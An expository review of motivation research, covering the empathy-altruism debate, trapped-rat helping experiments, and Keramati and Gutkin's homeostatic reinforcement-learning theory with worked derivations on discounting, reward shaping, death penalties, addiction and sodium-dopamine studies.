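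Batson suspected that the money and the talk of mood-fixing drugs had distracted people from Elaine and so reduced their empathy. David Schroeder, John Dovidio and colleagues tested the mood-fixing idea again in 1988 and found no reliable drop in helping among people with high empathy. In 1989, Batson's group tried a less intrusive method, telling some participants that they would soon watch a film sure to put them in a good mood, whether they helped or not. Highly empathic participants helped just as often when they expected the film, though they could have waited for it if they had only wanted to feel better.

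The dispute then moved from mood to whether helpers see the other person as part of themselves. In a 1997 paper, Cialdini and colleagues summarise Batson's hypothesis as the claim that purely altruistic action can reliably occur if empathic concern comes first. They argued that the conditions that produce such concern, such as closeness and similarity, also make people feel that they and the other person overlap, so someone who sees part of herself in the person she helps isn't helping selflessly. In their data, empathic concern no longer predicted helping once they took this feeling of "oneness" into account. Batson and colleagues replied the same year with experiments in which empathy for a stranger increased helping, and measures of self-other merging could not explain the increase.

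Batson seems to have won the argument about mood, because the 1989 experiment offered people the better mood that Cialdini said they wanted, and it made no difference to whether they helped. He couldn't conclusively establish altruism, though, because a critic can always suggest another private benefit, such as escaping guilt, and each one needs its own experiment. Hull's defenders could likewise propose sensations nobody could measure, but Cialdini defined the sadness in his explanation well enough for Batson to test it.

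### A cagemate in a tube

Batson and Shaw doubted that many species could have ultimate goals, because they thought such goals required a well-developed neocortex. But the question of helping in rats came up again in 2011, when Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason, at the University of Chicago, put a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut in a plastic tube. Only the free rat could open the door, by tipping it over or pushing it up, and the researchers had not trained it to.

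Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats came to open the door regularly, compared with 5 of 40 in the control groups, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat. The rats that learned took about a week. When a second tube contained chocolate chips, they opened both tubes about equally fast and ate an average of 3.5 of the five chips, which left some for the cagemate.

On the radio programme Science Friday (2011), the host raised Lavery and Foley's objection with Mason, suggesting that perhaps the free rat just wanted the noise to stop. Mason answered that her group had recorded alarm calls in only 13 per cent of sessions, and that rats opened the door in sessions without any. This makes noise an unlikely explanation for why practised rats open the door. Her answer is a little less convincing for the learning phase, because calls were more common during the first three days, at 20 to 27 per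 cent of recordings. Even without calls, the free rat might be relieving its own distress, since the sight or smell of its trapped partner might upset it. Mason's group concluded that rats open the door to end distress, but left open whether that distress was the partner's or the free rat's own.

### An anti-anxiety drug

If the free rat's own distress drives it to help, a drug that calms it should reduce helping. Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, gave free rats midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug. Midazolam also sedates, so the researchers tested whether other drugged rats could still open the door to a tube of chocolate. Another group received nadolol, which blocks some bodily effects of stress, such as a racing heart, but doesn't enter the brain.

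| Mean openings in 12 days | Trapped cagemate | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 5.7 | not tested |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | not tested |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose opened the tube for chocolate five times as often as for a cagemate, so they weren't too sleepy or confused to open the door. Rats on the low dose freed their cagemates about as often as rats injected with salt water, although they didn't get faster over the 12 days. Oddly, the salt-water rats rarely opened the tube for chocolate. The researchers suggest that the injections made these rats anxious about entering the middle of the arena, or that midazolam made chocolate taste better. Each chocolate group had only eight rats, so the comparison is limited evidence.

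Before the helping tests in the same study, 20 free rats spent 40 minutes with a trapped cagemate while tape held the door shut, and the experimenters measured the rise in their corticosterone, a stress hormone. The rats with the largest rises later helped least, and the hormone accounted for about half of the variation in how quickly rats opened the door. A simple relief theory predicts instead that the most stressed rats would open it fastest.

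Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues propose an inverted U, with most helping at moderate stress, since a calm rat has no reason to act and a very frightened one can't act usefully. This is plausible, but the low-stress half of the curve comes from giving rats midazolam, and the high-stress half from measuring their corticosterone. Midazolam reduces anxiety in the brain, whereas corticosterone can also rise with pleasant excitement, and the researchers say that calming a rat with the drug isn't the same as giving it a low hormone response.

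Neither experiment let the free rat leave. The 2016 arena was a box 50 centimetres square, which is closer to Batson's difficult escape than to his easy one. In 2019 Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues added a dark compartment, which rats like, where the free rat could retreat from its trapped cagemate. All but one of the rats with this option still learned to open the tube, but they took significantly longer than rats without it. By Batson's reasoning, the delay suggests that the rats were partly motivated by relief of their own distress, though they also had some other motive, since they still opened the tube when they could retreat.

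### Distress or company?

Rats might free a trapped cagemate for company, since they can play with it once it is out. A reviewer of a later trapped-rat paper in the journal eLife objected that "helping" and "empathy" are explanations of the rats' behavior rather than descriptions of it. The reviewer pointed out that rats will work for a chance to play with another rat, or even to fight one.

The 2011 experiment had tried to rule this out with a tube that opened into a separate compartment, so the rats couldn't meet. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate and stopped when the tube was empty. But these rats had first learned to open the door in the ordinary arrangement, which allowed contact. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) cites two other research groups, which found that untrained rats did not keep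 opening a door that released the partner into a distant chamber.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues answer that if the rats given midazolam had wanted company, they should have opened the door for a cagemate as readily as they did for chocolate. This assumes that the drug doesn't reduce the desire for company. Their paper mentions that drugs of this type can reduce the release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, so the assumption may be wrong. A 2015 experiment by Nobuya Sato and colleagues supports them better. Rats opened a door for a partner in a pool of water, but not when the pool was dry, although opening it allowed contact in both cases.

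Two 2021 studies also weaken the comparison with chocolate. In *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation*, rats had to do more work for each successive reward, and they worked harder for sucrose than for freeing a cagemate or meeting an untrapped one. In *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, Wan, Kirkman and colleagues offered rats repeated choices between sucrose and time with a familiar partner, and found no altruistic sharing.

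Nugroho and colleagues question whether the tube upsets rats. Rats burrow, and a plastic tube resembles a tunnel. They cite an experiment in which rats that had spent ten minutes locked in a tube learned to press a lever to get back in, and their own previously trapped rats spent more time in and near the open tube than expected by chance. If the trapped rat isn't distressed, its partner can't catch distress from it. However, the tube's appeal can't explain all the door-opening. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats already trained to open the door opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube.

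Another team cited by Nugroho and colleagues caused obvious distress by putting the partner in a cylinder too small to turn around in. The partner struggled, urinated and defecated. The free rats never pressed the lever that would have released it, and they stayed away from the cylinder. Nugroho and colleagues treat this as evidence against empathy in rats. The result is easier to reconcile with the relief theory, because a rat distressed by its partner's distress can also relieve its own by moving away.

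## Reward defined as drive reduction, 2006 to 2014

Roboticists kept using drives after Hull's theory fell out of favor. A robot that has to recharge its battery and also do a job must choose between the two, and giving each need a number is a convenient way to do that. In 1994 Hugues Bersini used reinforcement learning to train an agent to regulate its internal variables, punishing it whenever one of them left a permitted zone. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, represented a robot's possibly conflicting goals as drives on comparable scales, with priorities that could change during the robot's lifetime. They based the robot's reward on changes in its drives. This gives a learner more guidance than Bersini's scheme, which, like Ashby's homeostat, gives no signal until a variable is already out of range.

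In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin based a theory of animal motivation on the same kind of reward. They mention both robotics papers as earlier work. They contributed an exact definition of drive and used it to prove the link between reward and bodily stability. The 2014 version adds simulations of animal experiments.

### The drive formula

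Keramati and Gutkin picture the body as a point in a space with one axis for each regulated variable. If the variables have current values h₁, h₂ and so on up to h_N, and set points h₁*, h₂* and so on, the drive is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

To compute drive, one raises each internal variable's deviation from its setpoint to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. An outcome such as a meal changes the internal state, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive. A salty snack might raise energy by 0.1 and lower hydration by 0.05.

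With n = 2 and m = 1, the formula gives the sum of squared deviations. With n = m = 2, it gives ordinary straight-line distance. The 2014 paper by Keramati and Gutkin sets the condition n > m > 1. Because n is larger than m, each further bit of deviation adds more drive than the last. Because m is larger than 1, one need affects the reward for relieving another, which doesn't happen with a plain sum of squares. (The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2. This must be a slip, because an animal whose only need was food would then value a meal less the hungrier it was.)

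A convenient choice is n = 4 and m = 2. With a single variable, the drive is then the squared deviation again, so a meal that raises an agent's energy from 0.7 to 0.8 still gives a reward of 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution fixes the exponents and the set points. They also connect drive to "surprise", which in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy theory measures how improbable it is to find an organism in a given state. If the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−D), its surprise is D plus a constant, and an animal that reduces its drive moves towards the states typical of its species. Because this relationship is proposed rather than measured, it gives no independent check on the shape of D.

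### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

Call the drive at the start D₀ and the drives after the next three steps D₁, D₂ and D₃. The three rewards are the successive differences, so the return is

return = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃)

D₁ appears twice. The agent loses D₁ when it arrives in that state, and gets γD₁ back when it leaves, which makes a net loss of (1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ contributes a net loss of γ(1 − γ)D₂. If the path ends at the set point, D₃ is zero, and

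return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂)

Longer paths add more terms of the same kind:

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, the drive it starts with. As long as γ is below 1, the factor (1 − γ) is positive, so the agent can increase the return only by reducing the sum in the second bracket, which is the discounted total of its future drives. A policy therefore maximises the return if and only if it minimises the discounted deviation, which is Keramati and Gutkin's central theorem.

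For example, an agent can go from 0.7 to the set point at 1.0 in three steps by eating steadily, or by first getting hungrier and then eating larger meals.

| | Steady meals | Hungrier first |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.7 → 0.8 → 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 0.6 → 0.8 → 1.0 |
| Drive | 0.09, 0.04, 0.01, 0 | 0.09, 0.16, 0.04, 0 |
| Rewards | 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.04 |
| Return from the rewards, γ = 0.9 | 0.0851 | 0.0704 |
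| Discounted sum of later drives | 0.049 | 0.196 |
| 0.09 − 0.1 × that sum | 0.0851 | 0.0704 |
| Return at γ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The fourth and sixth rows agree, as the theorem requires. In the last row the two paths are equally good because when γ is 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero and only the drives at the start and the end count. An agent that doesn't discount therefore has no reason to avoid nearly starving along the way if it will be well fed at the end.

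Keramati and Gutkin argue that this explains why animals discount the future, since seeking reward wouldn't keep them stable if they didn't. I think this argument is weaker than the theorem.

The argument for discounting assumes that reward is drive reduction. If an animal's reward were instead the negative of its drive at each moment, the animal would keep its body stable over a finite life without discounting.

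They correctly add that discounting is needed whatever its mathematical form, but the exact match between the two goals depends on that form. If the weight on future rewards falls by the same proportion at each step, as it does with γ, so does the net loss from each later drive. With hyperbolic discounting, where the weight falls quickly at first and then slowly, the agent still loses by deviating, but it minimises a differently weighted sum.

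The proof assumes only that the drive D at the end of one step is the drive at the start of the next. It would therefore work for any choice of m and n, and for a drive that included a partner's deviation. It also means that no experiment on animals could count against the proof. The testable part of the theory is the claim that animals find outcomes rewarding in proportion to how much they reduce a D of this shape.

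The theorem also doesn't establish how hard it is to find the best policy. The agent has to learn what to do in each combination of place and bodily condition, and Keramati and Gutkin concede that with many variables this becomes practically impossible for a simple learner. They point to a remedy from Konidaris and Barto, a learning method that exploits the structure of the problem. For instance, hunger doesn't change where a path leads, so the agent needn't relearn the map for every level of hunger.

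### Drive reduction as a form of shaping

Designers of learning agents often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by accident. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong if the agent finds a way to collect the extra rewards without reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that don't come from a potential, which is a number attached to each state. If the potential is Φ, the safe addition is

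γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Adding this to an agent's ordinary reward doesn't change its best policies. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other addition may change them, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

Yoshida and colleagues note that a 2024 paper relates homeostatic reward to shaping. The connection takes one line of algebra. If D is the drive before a step and D′ the drive after it, then

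D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first bracket is the shaping term for a potential of −D. The remaining term is a penalty of (1 − γ)D′ on the agent's drive at the end of the step. As long as the agent's life continues, an agent rewarded for drive reduction therefore has the same best policies as one penalized for its drive at every step. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears and only the shaping term is left, which explains why the agent is indifferent between paths in that case.

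If a designer rewarded falls in drive but did not penalise rises, the agent could indefinitely let its energy drop from 1.0 to 0.9 and eat its way back, earning a reward of 0.01 each time. Under the full formula, the agent loses 0.01 on the way down and gains 0.9 × 0.01 on the way up, a net loss of 0.001 per round trip.

### What it costs to die

Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that reach the set point, so it doesn't apply to an agent that dies on the way. One can still derive the penalty for dying from their formula. If a simulation ends when the agent dies, the agent receives no further rewards. An agent that lived for ever with its drive stuck at the same level would also receive none, because its drive would never change. Dying therefore carries exactly the same penalty as staying at the final deviation for ever.

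The theorem gives the same answer. If the episode ends after step T, the last drive reduces the return by γ^(T−1)D_T, because no later drive reduction offsets it. If the agent instead stayed at D_T forever, it would lose (1 − γ)D_T at each step, and the discounted losses would also sum to γ^(T−1)D_T.

An agent that starves to death at an energy of 0.2 takes the same large loss as one that lives at 0.2 permanently. An agent that dies at its set point loses nothing, and it avoids a loss of 0.01 if its energy would otherwise have fallen to 0.9 and stayed there. More generally, continuing to live is worth more than stopping only if the discounted average of the agent's future drives is lower than its current drive.

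If the reward at every step is minus the agent's drive, the result is different, again by derivation. Every reward is then zero or negative, and death ends the negative rewards. For example, an agent whose energy stays at 0.8 has a constant drive of 0.04, but it could instead jump off a ledge and die with its energy at 0.5 and its drive at 0.25.

| γ = 0.9 | Live on at 0.8 | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is the fall in drive | 0 | 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21 |
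| Reward is minus the drive | −0.04 × 10 = −0.40 | −0.25 |

An agent stays alive if it is rewarded for reducing its drive, but jumps off a ledge if it is penalized for the drive itself. By the shaping argument, the two rewards are equivalent if the agent's life never ends. If it does end, they are equivalent only if the potential after death is zero, which would mean treating a dead agent as if it had no drive. A programmer could do this by accident, by resetting the body to its set points before computing the last reward. The agent would then receive its whole remaining drive as a reward for dying, so it would also tend to jump off ledges.

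### Hunger, risk and competing needs

When n > m > 1 and the body stays below its set points, the value of food rises with hunger and portion size, but each extra unit in a portion adds less than the one before.

These diminishing returns make the agent risk-averse. An agent at 0.7 gets a reward of 0.05 from a guaranteed meal of 0.1. An even chance of a meal of 0.2 or nothing gives it a reward of either 0.08 or 0, which averages 0.04, although the expected amount of food is the same. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could choose between two compartments with the same average food, one with a steady supply and one with a variable supply. The agent started at its set point, and the average food matched the energy it used. It learned to prefer the steady compartment, because rare large deviations raise the drive more than frequent small ones.

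Losses also count for more than gains. At 0.7, gaining 0.1 gives a reward of 0.05, while losing 0.1 gives a reward of −0.07. Yoshida and colleagues see a match with the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people choose between gambles. The match is partial, since people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, whereas this agent avoids risk for both gains and losses. The 2014 paper lists such differences between gains and losses among those its drive function doesn't yet explain.

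The theory differs most clearly from Hull's in how one need affects another. Suppose the agent at 0.7 is also 0.4 short of water. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal of 0.1 lowers its drive from √(0.3⁴ + 0.4⁴), or about 0.184, to √(0.2⁴ + 0.4⁴), or about 0.165. Thirst has reduced the reward for the meal from 0.05 to about 0.019. A drink of 0.1 would earn about 0.056, so the agent should drink first. With a plain sum of squares, the meal would still earn 0.05, however thirsty the agent was.

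Keramati and Gutkin cite a large body of experiments in which thirst weakens responses for food and hunger weakens responses for water. Calcium deprivation likewise reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger reduces sexual behaviour. These findings conflict with Hull's single drive, which implies that thirst should make a rat work harder for food.

Keramati and Gutkin still found a place for Hull's general drive, in habits. Some researchers think that a habit stores how valuable an action has been but not what the action produces, so a hungry animal can't tell which of its habits lead to food. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal instead multiplies the value of every habit by the ratio of its new drive to its old one. They consider this exact when all the deviations have grown by the same factor. But this scaling seems to overshoot when meals have a fixed size. If drive is the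 squared deviation and a single deficit grows from 0.1 to 0.2, drive quadruples, but the reward for a meal that reduces the deficit by 0.1 only triples, from 0.01 to 0.03.

### Judging food by its taste

A formula that calculates reward only after the body changes would have the same difficulties with saccharin and slow digestion as Hull's theory. It would also be hard to reconcile with more recent findings about dopamine neurons, brain cells whose firing many researchers interpret as a signal for learning from reward. These neurons respond to unexpected food at once, long before the animal has digested it.

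Keramati and Gutkin's solution is to separate the true effect of a food, K, from the animal's estimate of it, K̂, which comes from taste, smell and other sensations. The reward uses the estimate:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

Here H is the current state of the body. The body still changes by K. For saccharin, K is zero but K̂ is not. If an agent with energy 0.7 judges a sip to be worth 0.1 of energy, it receives a reward of 0.05. Its energy stays at 0.7, so the next sip also earns 0.05, whereas a second portion of real food would earn 0.03.

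Estimating drive reduction from taste explains why hungry rats work for saccharin, provided that they don't correct the estimate. Keramati and Gutkin allow the estimate to come from either learning or evolution. Rats' liking for saccharin doesn't fade as a learned estimate should, so an inherited response to sweetness looks more likely. But Holman's rats learned to prefer a flavour paired with food delivered to the stomach. The theory probably needs both sources, and it doesn't specify when learning overrides the inherited response.

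If reward depends on taste, food that bypasses the mouth shouldn't be rewarding. The 2011 paper cites Miller and Kessen's milk experiment in support, but the rats in that experiment did learn from milk they never tasted. An animal that also sensed nutrients in its gut could learn this way, but the simulations set K̂ to zero whenever water or food enters by tube.

In 1969 D. McFarland published experiments that fit the formula better. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water by mouth to one group and through a tube into the stomach to the other. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The animals that could drink pecked the yellow key increasingly often, then less and less, while those with the tube never made a habit of pecking it.

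Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in simulation. Pecking rises as the agent learns that the yellow key gives water, then falls as the agent approaches its set point, where more water is worth little. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward explains only the rise, and classical feedback models explain only the fall. Reproducing the tube group's failure is less impressive, because the modellers assumed that water the agent can't taste has an estimated value of zero.

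McFarland also found that how much an animal drank before stopping depended on the total water it received, whether by mouth or by tube. In the simulation, an agent that gets half of each portion by mouth and half by tube stops at the same total as one that drinks it all. But the agent that gets half by tube values each peck less, so it pecks more slowly and takes longer to fill up. Keramati and Gutkin offer this difference in speed as a prediction.

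Their theorem holds only if the taste estimates are right on average. To model overeating, they add a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the animal's need. With squared deviations, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, where K is the amount a meal supplies. If a meal supplies 0.1 and has a bonus of 0.02, an agent with a set point of 1.0 behaves as if it were 1.1. The meal that takes it from 1.0 to 1.1 now has a reward of 0.01 instead of −0.01, so the agent eats it and then stops. This describes overeating well, but the bonus is not drive reduction, and a modeller who may add one wherever animals eat too much can fit the model to almost any diet.

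### Acting before the need arises

Rats that have learned to expect cold start shivering before it arrives, which raises their temperature above normal. Hull's theory had trouble explaining this behaviour, because the animal creates a deviation when nothing is yet wrong. The behaviour can be worthwhile if the animal maximises the discounted sum of its future rewards, because warming up early reduces the later drop in temperature.

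In Keramati and Gutkin's example, a cue comes one step before the cold, and the animal's temperature returns to normal one step after the cold. Suppose the cold lowers body temperature by two degrees, γ is 0.9 and drive is the squared deviation from the set point. The animal starts at its set point, so by the theorem its return is −0.1 × (drive after shivering + 0.9 × drive in the cold).

| Warming before the cold | Drive after shivering | Drive in the cold | Return |
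|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | −0.36 |
| One degree | 1 | 1 | −0.19 |
| Two degrees | 4 | 0 | −0.40 |

The best response is to warm up beforehand by about half the expected drop, so that the animal is a little too warm and then a little too cold. Warming up by the full amount is worse than doing nothing, because the animal then experiences the full deviation one step earlier. If γ is 1, the returns from all three choices are zero and the animal has no reason to prepare.

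Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that a drug that changes how strongly an animal discounts the future should change how often it prepares. In this example, the advantage of warming up by one degree grows as γ falls from 1 to about 0.67, then shrinks, and disappears at 0.33, when the animal gives little weight to the coming cold. An experimenter would therefore need to know the animal's starting γ, at least roughly, to predict whether the drug would make it prepare more or less often.

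The 2014 paper applies the idea to rats given alcohol. In a 1980 experiment by J. G. Mansfield and C. L. Cunningham, a distinctive cue came before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. After four sessions without ethanol, this response had weakened, and the next injection once again cooled them more.

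In the simulation, an agent sees the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. Ethanol follows an hour later in both cases. The value of each choice is the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. On average across 500 simulated agents, the warming response became more common with training, the drop in temperature shrank, and the agents overheated when no ethanol followed the cue.

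The simulation reproduces the order of events seen in the rats. It shows that drive reduction is enough to produce anticipation, although the modellers built in the warming response and chose its effect on temperature. A stricter test would use an action that the animal has to discover. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. They contrast this with allostasis, the theory that the body adjusts its set points to meet expected demands. In their reading, allostasis treats anticipatory responses as reflexes.

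The way the agent weighs time leads to two further predictions. Offered one outcome that reduces its deviation and another that increases it by the same amount, an animal should take the helpful one first. And if the food delivered by a lever drops from 1 gram to 0.125 grams, the animal should press in a short burst before settling into a new, faster rhythm. It waits as long as usual before its next press because it expects a full portion, and then needs several small ones to reach its set point. In a classical feedback model, the animal acts only to stay above a threshold, so it switches to the faster rhythm without a burst.

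### Dangerous lessons and missing needs

Learning by trial and error is risky when some errors are fatal, such as letting body temperature reach 45°C. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agent rarely makes such errors, because a long run of steps in the wrong direction is improbable, and each such step punishes the agent and makes another less likely. They started simulated agents 30 units from the set point, with no knowledge of which direction was better. Over 1,500 trials, the average agent moved to the set point, and none of 100,000 agents strayed more than 61 units from it.

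This is reassuring only if 61 units is survivable, and the learning rule doesn't take the fatal limit into account. The agents could also step back one unit at any time, whereas a hungry animal in an empty field keeps getting hungrier whatever it does. Inherited fears and reflexes presumably do much to keep animals within survivable limits before learning starts.

The revived theory explains saccharin and anticipation better than it explains rewards that meet no obvious need. Keramati and Gutkin say that it applies only where the body regulates some variable, and they leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty to future work. They also accept that evolution can favour behaviour that sacrifices the body's stability, as when parents give up their own safety for their young. Adding a need for puzzles to explain the behaviour of Harlow's monkeys would only bring back his manipulation drive.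 A partner's hunger is easier to include, because the partner's energy level is a measurable variable with its own set point.

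## Tests in animals and simulated bodies, 2017 to 2026

Several of the animal experiments that Keramati and Gutkin simulated in 2014 were decades old. Since then, researchers have compared the theory with dopamine recordings from rats and used its reward to train simulated animals that must move their own limbs to reach food. The results mostly favour the theory, though some follow from assumptions the modellers built in.

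### Salt and dopamine

Rats normally avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly after a drug has made them lose sodium. Salt is therefore a good test of the theory, which implies that the same taste should be punishing or rewarding depending on the state of the body.

In 2016, Cone and colleagues put salt solution into rats' mouths and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Dopamine rose in rats that were short of sodium and stayed at baseline in rats that had enough. In 2018, Fortin and Roitman found that lithium chloride also raised dopamine in sodium-depleted rats, while potassium chloride did not. Lithium can't relieve a sodium deficit, but it stimulates the same taste fibres as sodium. The response therefore depended on both the rat's need and the taste, as expected if rats estimate from taste how much a food will reduce their drive.

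In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce these results with an agent whose only body variable is its sodium level. Every 15 simulated seconds, the agent drinks from one of two bottles or does nothing. It learns how rewarding each bottle has been and how much sodium a salty taste brings, starting from an inborn guess. Dopamine in the model corresponds to the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent gets and the reward it expected.

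The researchers fitted the agent to a ten-minute choice test in which potassium solution made up about a tenth of what sodium-depleted rats drank. They then compared the agent's prediction errors with the dopamine recordings, which they hadn't used for fitting. The errors were large for sodium and lithium but not for potassium, and smaller in the last five of ten salt infusions than in the first five. Dopamine in the rats followed the same pattern. This comparison was the main advance, since Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita had already matched rats' choices between salt solution and water with a similar agent in 2022.

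The decline over ten infusions is weaker support than it looks, because prediction errors shrink whenever an animal comes to expect a reward, even if its needs stay the same. The simulated rat started at a sodium level of 2, and each infusion added about 0.4. If its set point was 212, as in the simulated drinking test, ten infusions relieved less than 2 per cent of its deficit, so nearly all of the decline must have come from learning. The comparison also used only five or six rats per condition, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the conditions did not differ.

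Rats that have enough sodium provide a more direct test. The simulated agent's prediction error is negative in this case, because more salt takes it past its set point, but dopamine in real rats stays at baseline. Duriez and colleagues suggest that the baseline is so low that dopamine can't fall further. If so, rats with a higher baseline should show a dip. Without such a measurement, researchers can't use the model to distinguish a salt solution that rats find unpleasant from one they find neutral.

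In the lithium simulations, when the agent could drink both sodium and lithium, its estimate of the sodium in a salty sip settled at about half the true value, because it drank the two about equally often and only the sodium helped. When it had only lithium, the estimate fell almost to zero, and within 25 simulated minutes the agent chose to drink only about a fifth of the time. Rats kept their preference for saccharin for 165 days, so a learning rule this fast can't apply to every taste.

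### What the animal remembers

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, proposed a rival account of how the brain combines learning with need. They define motivation, m, as the distance below the set point, and the usefulness of a meal of size r as

U = mr − r²/2

In the rival model, a meal's usefulness is exactly half the reward calculated from squared deviations. For an animal 0.3 short of energy, a meal of 0.1 has a usefulness of 0.025, compared with a drive reduction of 0.05. The two accounts therefore agree about which meals are worth having, but they differ in what the animal stores. The rival model has two groups of neurons in the basal ganglia, a set of brain structures that help select actions. One group learns the meal's size, r, and the other learns r²/2. Dopamine conveys the current motivation and determines how much each group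 counts. The animal can then recalculate what a meal is worth when its need changes, without eating the meal again.

Duriez and colleagues' agent stores one value for each bottle, so if its sodium level suddenly dropped, it would have to drink again before its preference changed. Rats don't seem to need to drink again first. In an experiment by Berridge and Schulkin, rats with enough sodium learned that one cue came with salt and another with the sugar fructose. After the experimenters depleted their sodium, the rats consumed much more of the cue paired with salt. Other rats have shown such a change even though they had never been short of sodium before.

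Cone's group had also trained rats, either with or without a sodium deficit, to expect salt after a cue, and then tested them in one of the two states. A simple version of the rival model stores an estimate, V, of the amount of salt that follows the cue. The response to the cue is mV, and the response to the salt is m(r − V). The table shows the model's responses after 50 training trials, using the researchers' values of r = 0.5, m = 2 in depleted rats and m = 0.2 in rats near balance.

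| Trained | Tested | Model: cue | Model: salt | Dopamine in rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | Depleted | 1.00 | 0 | Rises at the cue |
| Depleted | Balanced | 0.10 | 0 | No response |
| Balanced | Depleted | 0.18 | 0.82 | Rises at the salt |
| Balanced | Balanced | 0.02 | 0.08 | No response |

The fit is good, but it depends on how slowly an animal learns when it has little need. In these figures, V changes on each trial by 0.1 × m × the prediction error, which is the rule van Swieten and Bogacz derive. Their description of the simulation leaves out this factor of m. Without it, rats trained in balance and tested when depleted would respond at 0.64 to the cue and 0.36 to the salt, the reverse of the observed order.

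An animal's need while learning can also have a lasting effect on its choices. Aw and colleagues trained 11 fish to find food in one arm of a Y-shaped maze when they were hungry and in the other arm when they were nearly full. When the fish could choose freely, they preferred the arm they had learned about when hungry, even if they were no longer hungry. The rival model reproduces this because an animal that has visited each arm in only one state can't separate the size of the meal from the need it met.

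This bears on an objection associated with the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes "wanting" something from liking it and from needing it. On his account, a cue can trigger strong wanting even when the outcome wouldn't benefit the body, as in addiction. The fish show a mild form of this, which stored values can explain. Yoshida and colleagues say in their 2025 review that drive reduction also explains why the same cue attracts an animal more when the animal is in need. But neither explains why someone might want a drug more and more while enjoying it less, so the theory needs something else to change to account for that.

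### Cocaine and moving set points

In 2017, Keramati, Ahmed and Gutkin proposed that the set point changes in cocaine addiction. According to Yoshida and colleagues, the 2017 model connects the explanation of addiction based on the drug's pleasure with the one based on relief from its absence. The model produces escalating use and relapses that depend on the dose.

An invented example shows how a moving set point can have this effect. Suppose a drug temporarily raises some internal variable by 0.3, and the agent is 0.2 below its set point of 1.0. The first dose takes the variable from 0.8 to 1.1, and the drive falls from 0.04 to 0.01, a reward of 0.03. The drug then wears off, but the dose has raised the set point to 1.1. The agent is now 0.3 below it, and the next dose has a reward of 0.09. If the set point rises by the same amount again, the third dose has a reward of 0.15. Each dose is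 more rewarding than the last because the agent starts further below its set point.

Over a full cycle, the first dose leaves the agent worse off, because it gains 0.03 but later loses 0.08 as the drive rises from 0.01 to 0.09. But if γ is 0.9 and the loss comes ten or more steps later, the loss has a discounted value of less than 0.03, so the agent takes the drug even if it predicts the drug's effects correctly. The discounting that ties reward to stability also allows the agent to accept a large deviation if it is far enough in the future.

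Set points that move are a problem for the theory outside addiction too, and supporters of allostasis can cite fever as an example. Yoshida and colleagues reply that an agent with fixed set points can behave as if they had moved. In their example, an infection disturbs an agent's immune signals, and a higher temperature helps return them to normal. An agent that minimises its total deviation from its set points over time may therefore let its temperature rise for a while.

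I think this is a good explanation of why fever could be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the set point stays fixed, because the behaviour might be the same if the set point rose. The difference matters for predicting reward. If the set point is fixed, the agent accepts a loss of reward from warming in return for a later benefit, whereas if the set point rises, the warming itself is rewarding.

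*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) replaces the set point with a preferred range for each variable. The agent is penalized when a variable leaves its range, and the penalty can be steeper on one side than on the other. A blood sugar reading of 110 would bring no penalty, as in Cannon's account. A separate signal predicts threats to the agent's stability and makes the agent more cautious, but it is not part of the reward. The paper presents this as an untested design for artificial agents.

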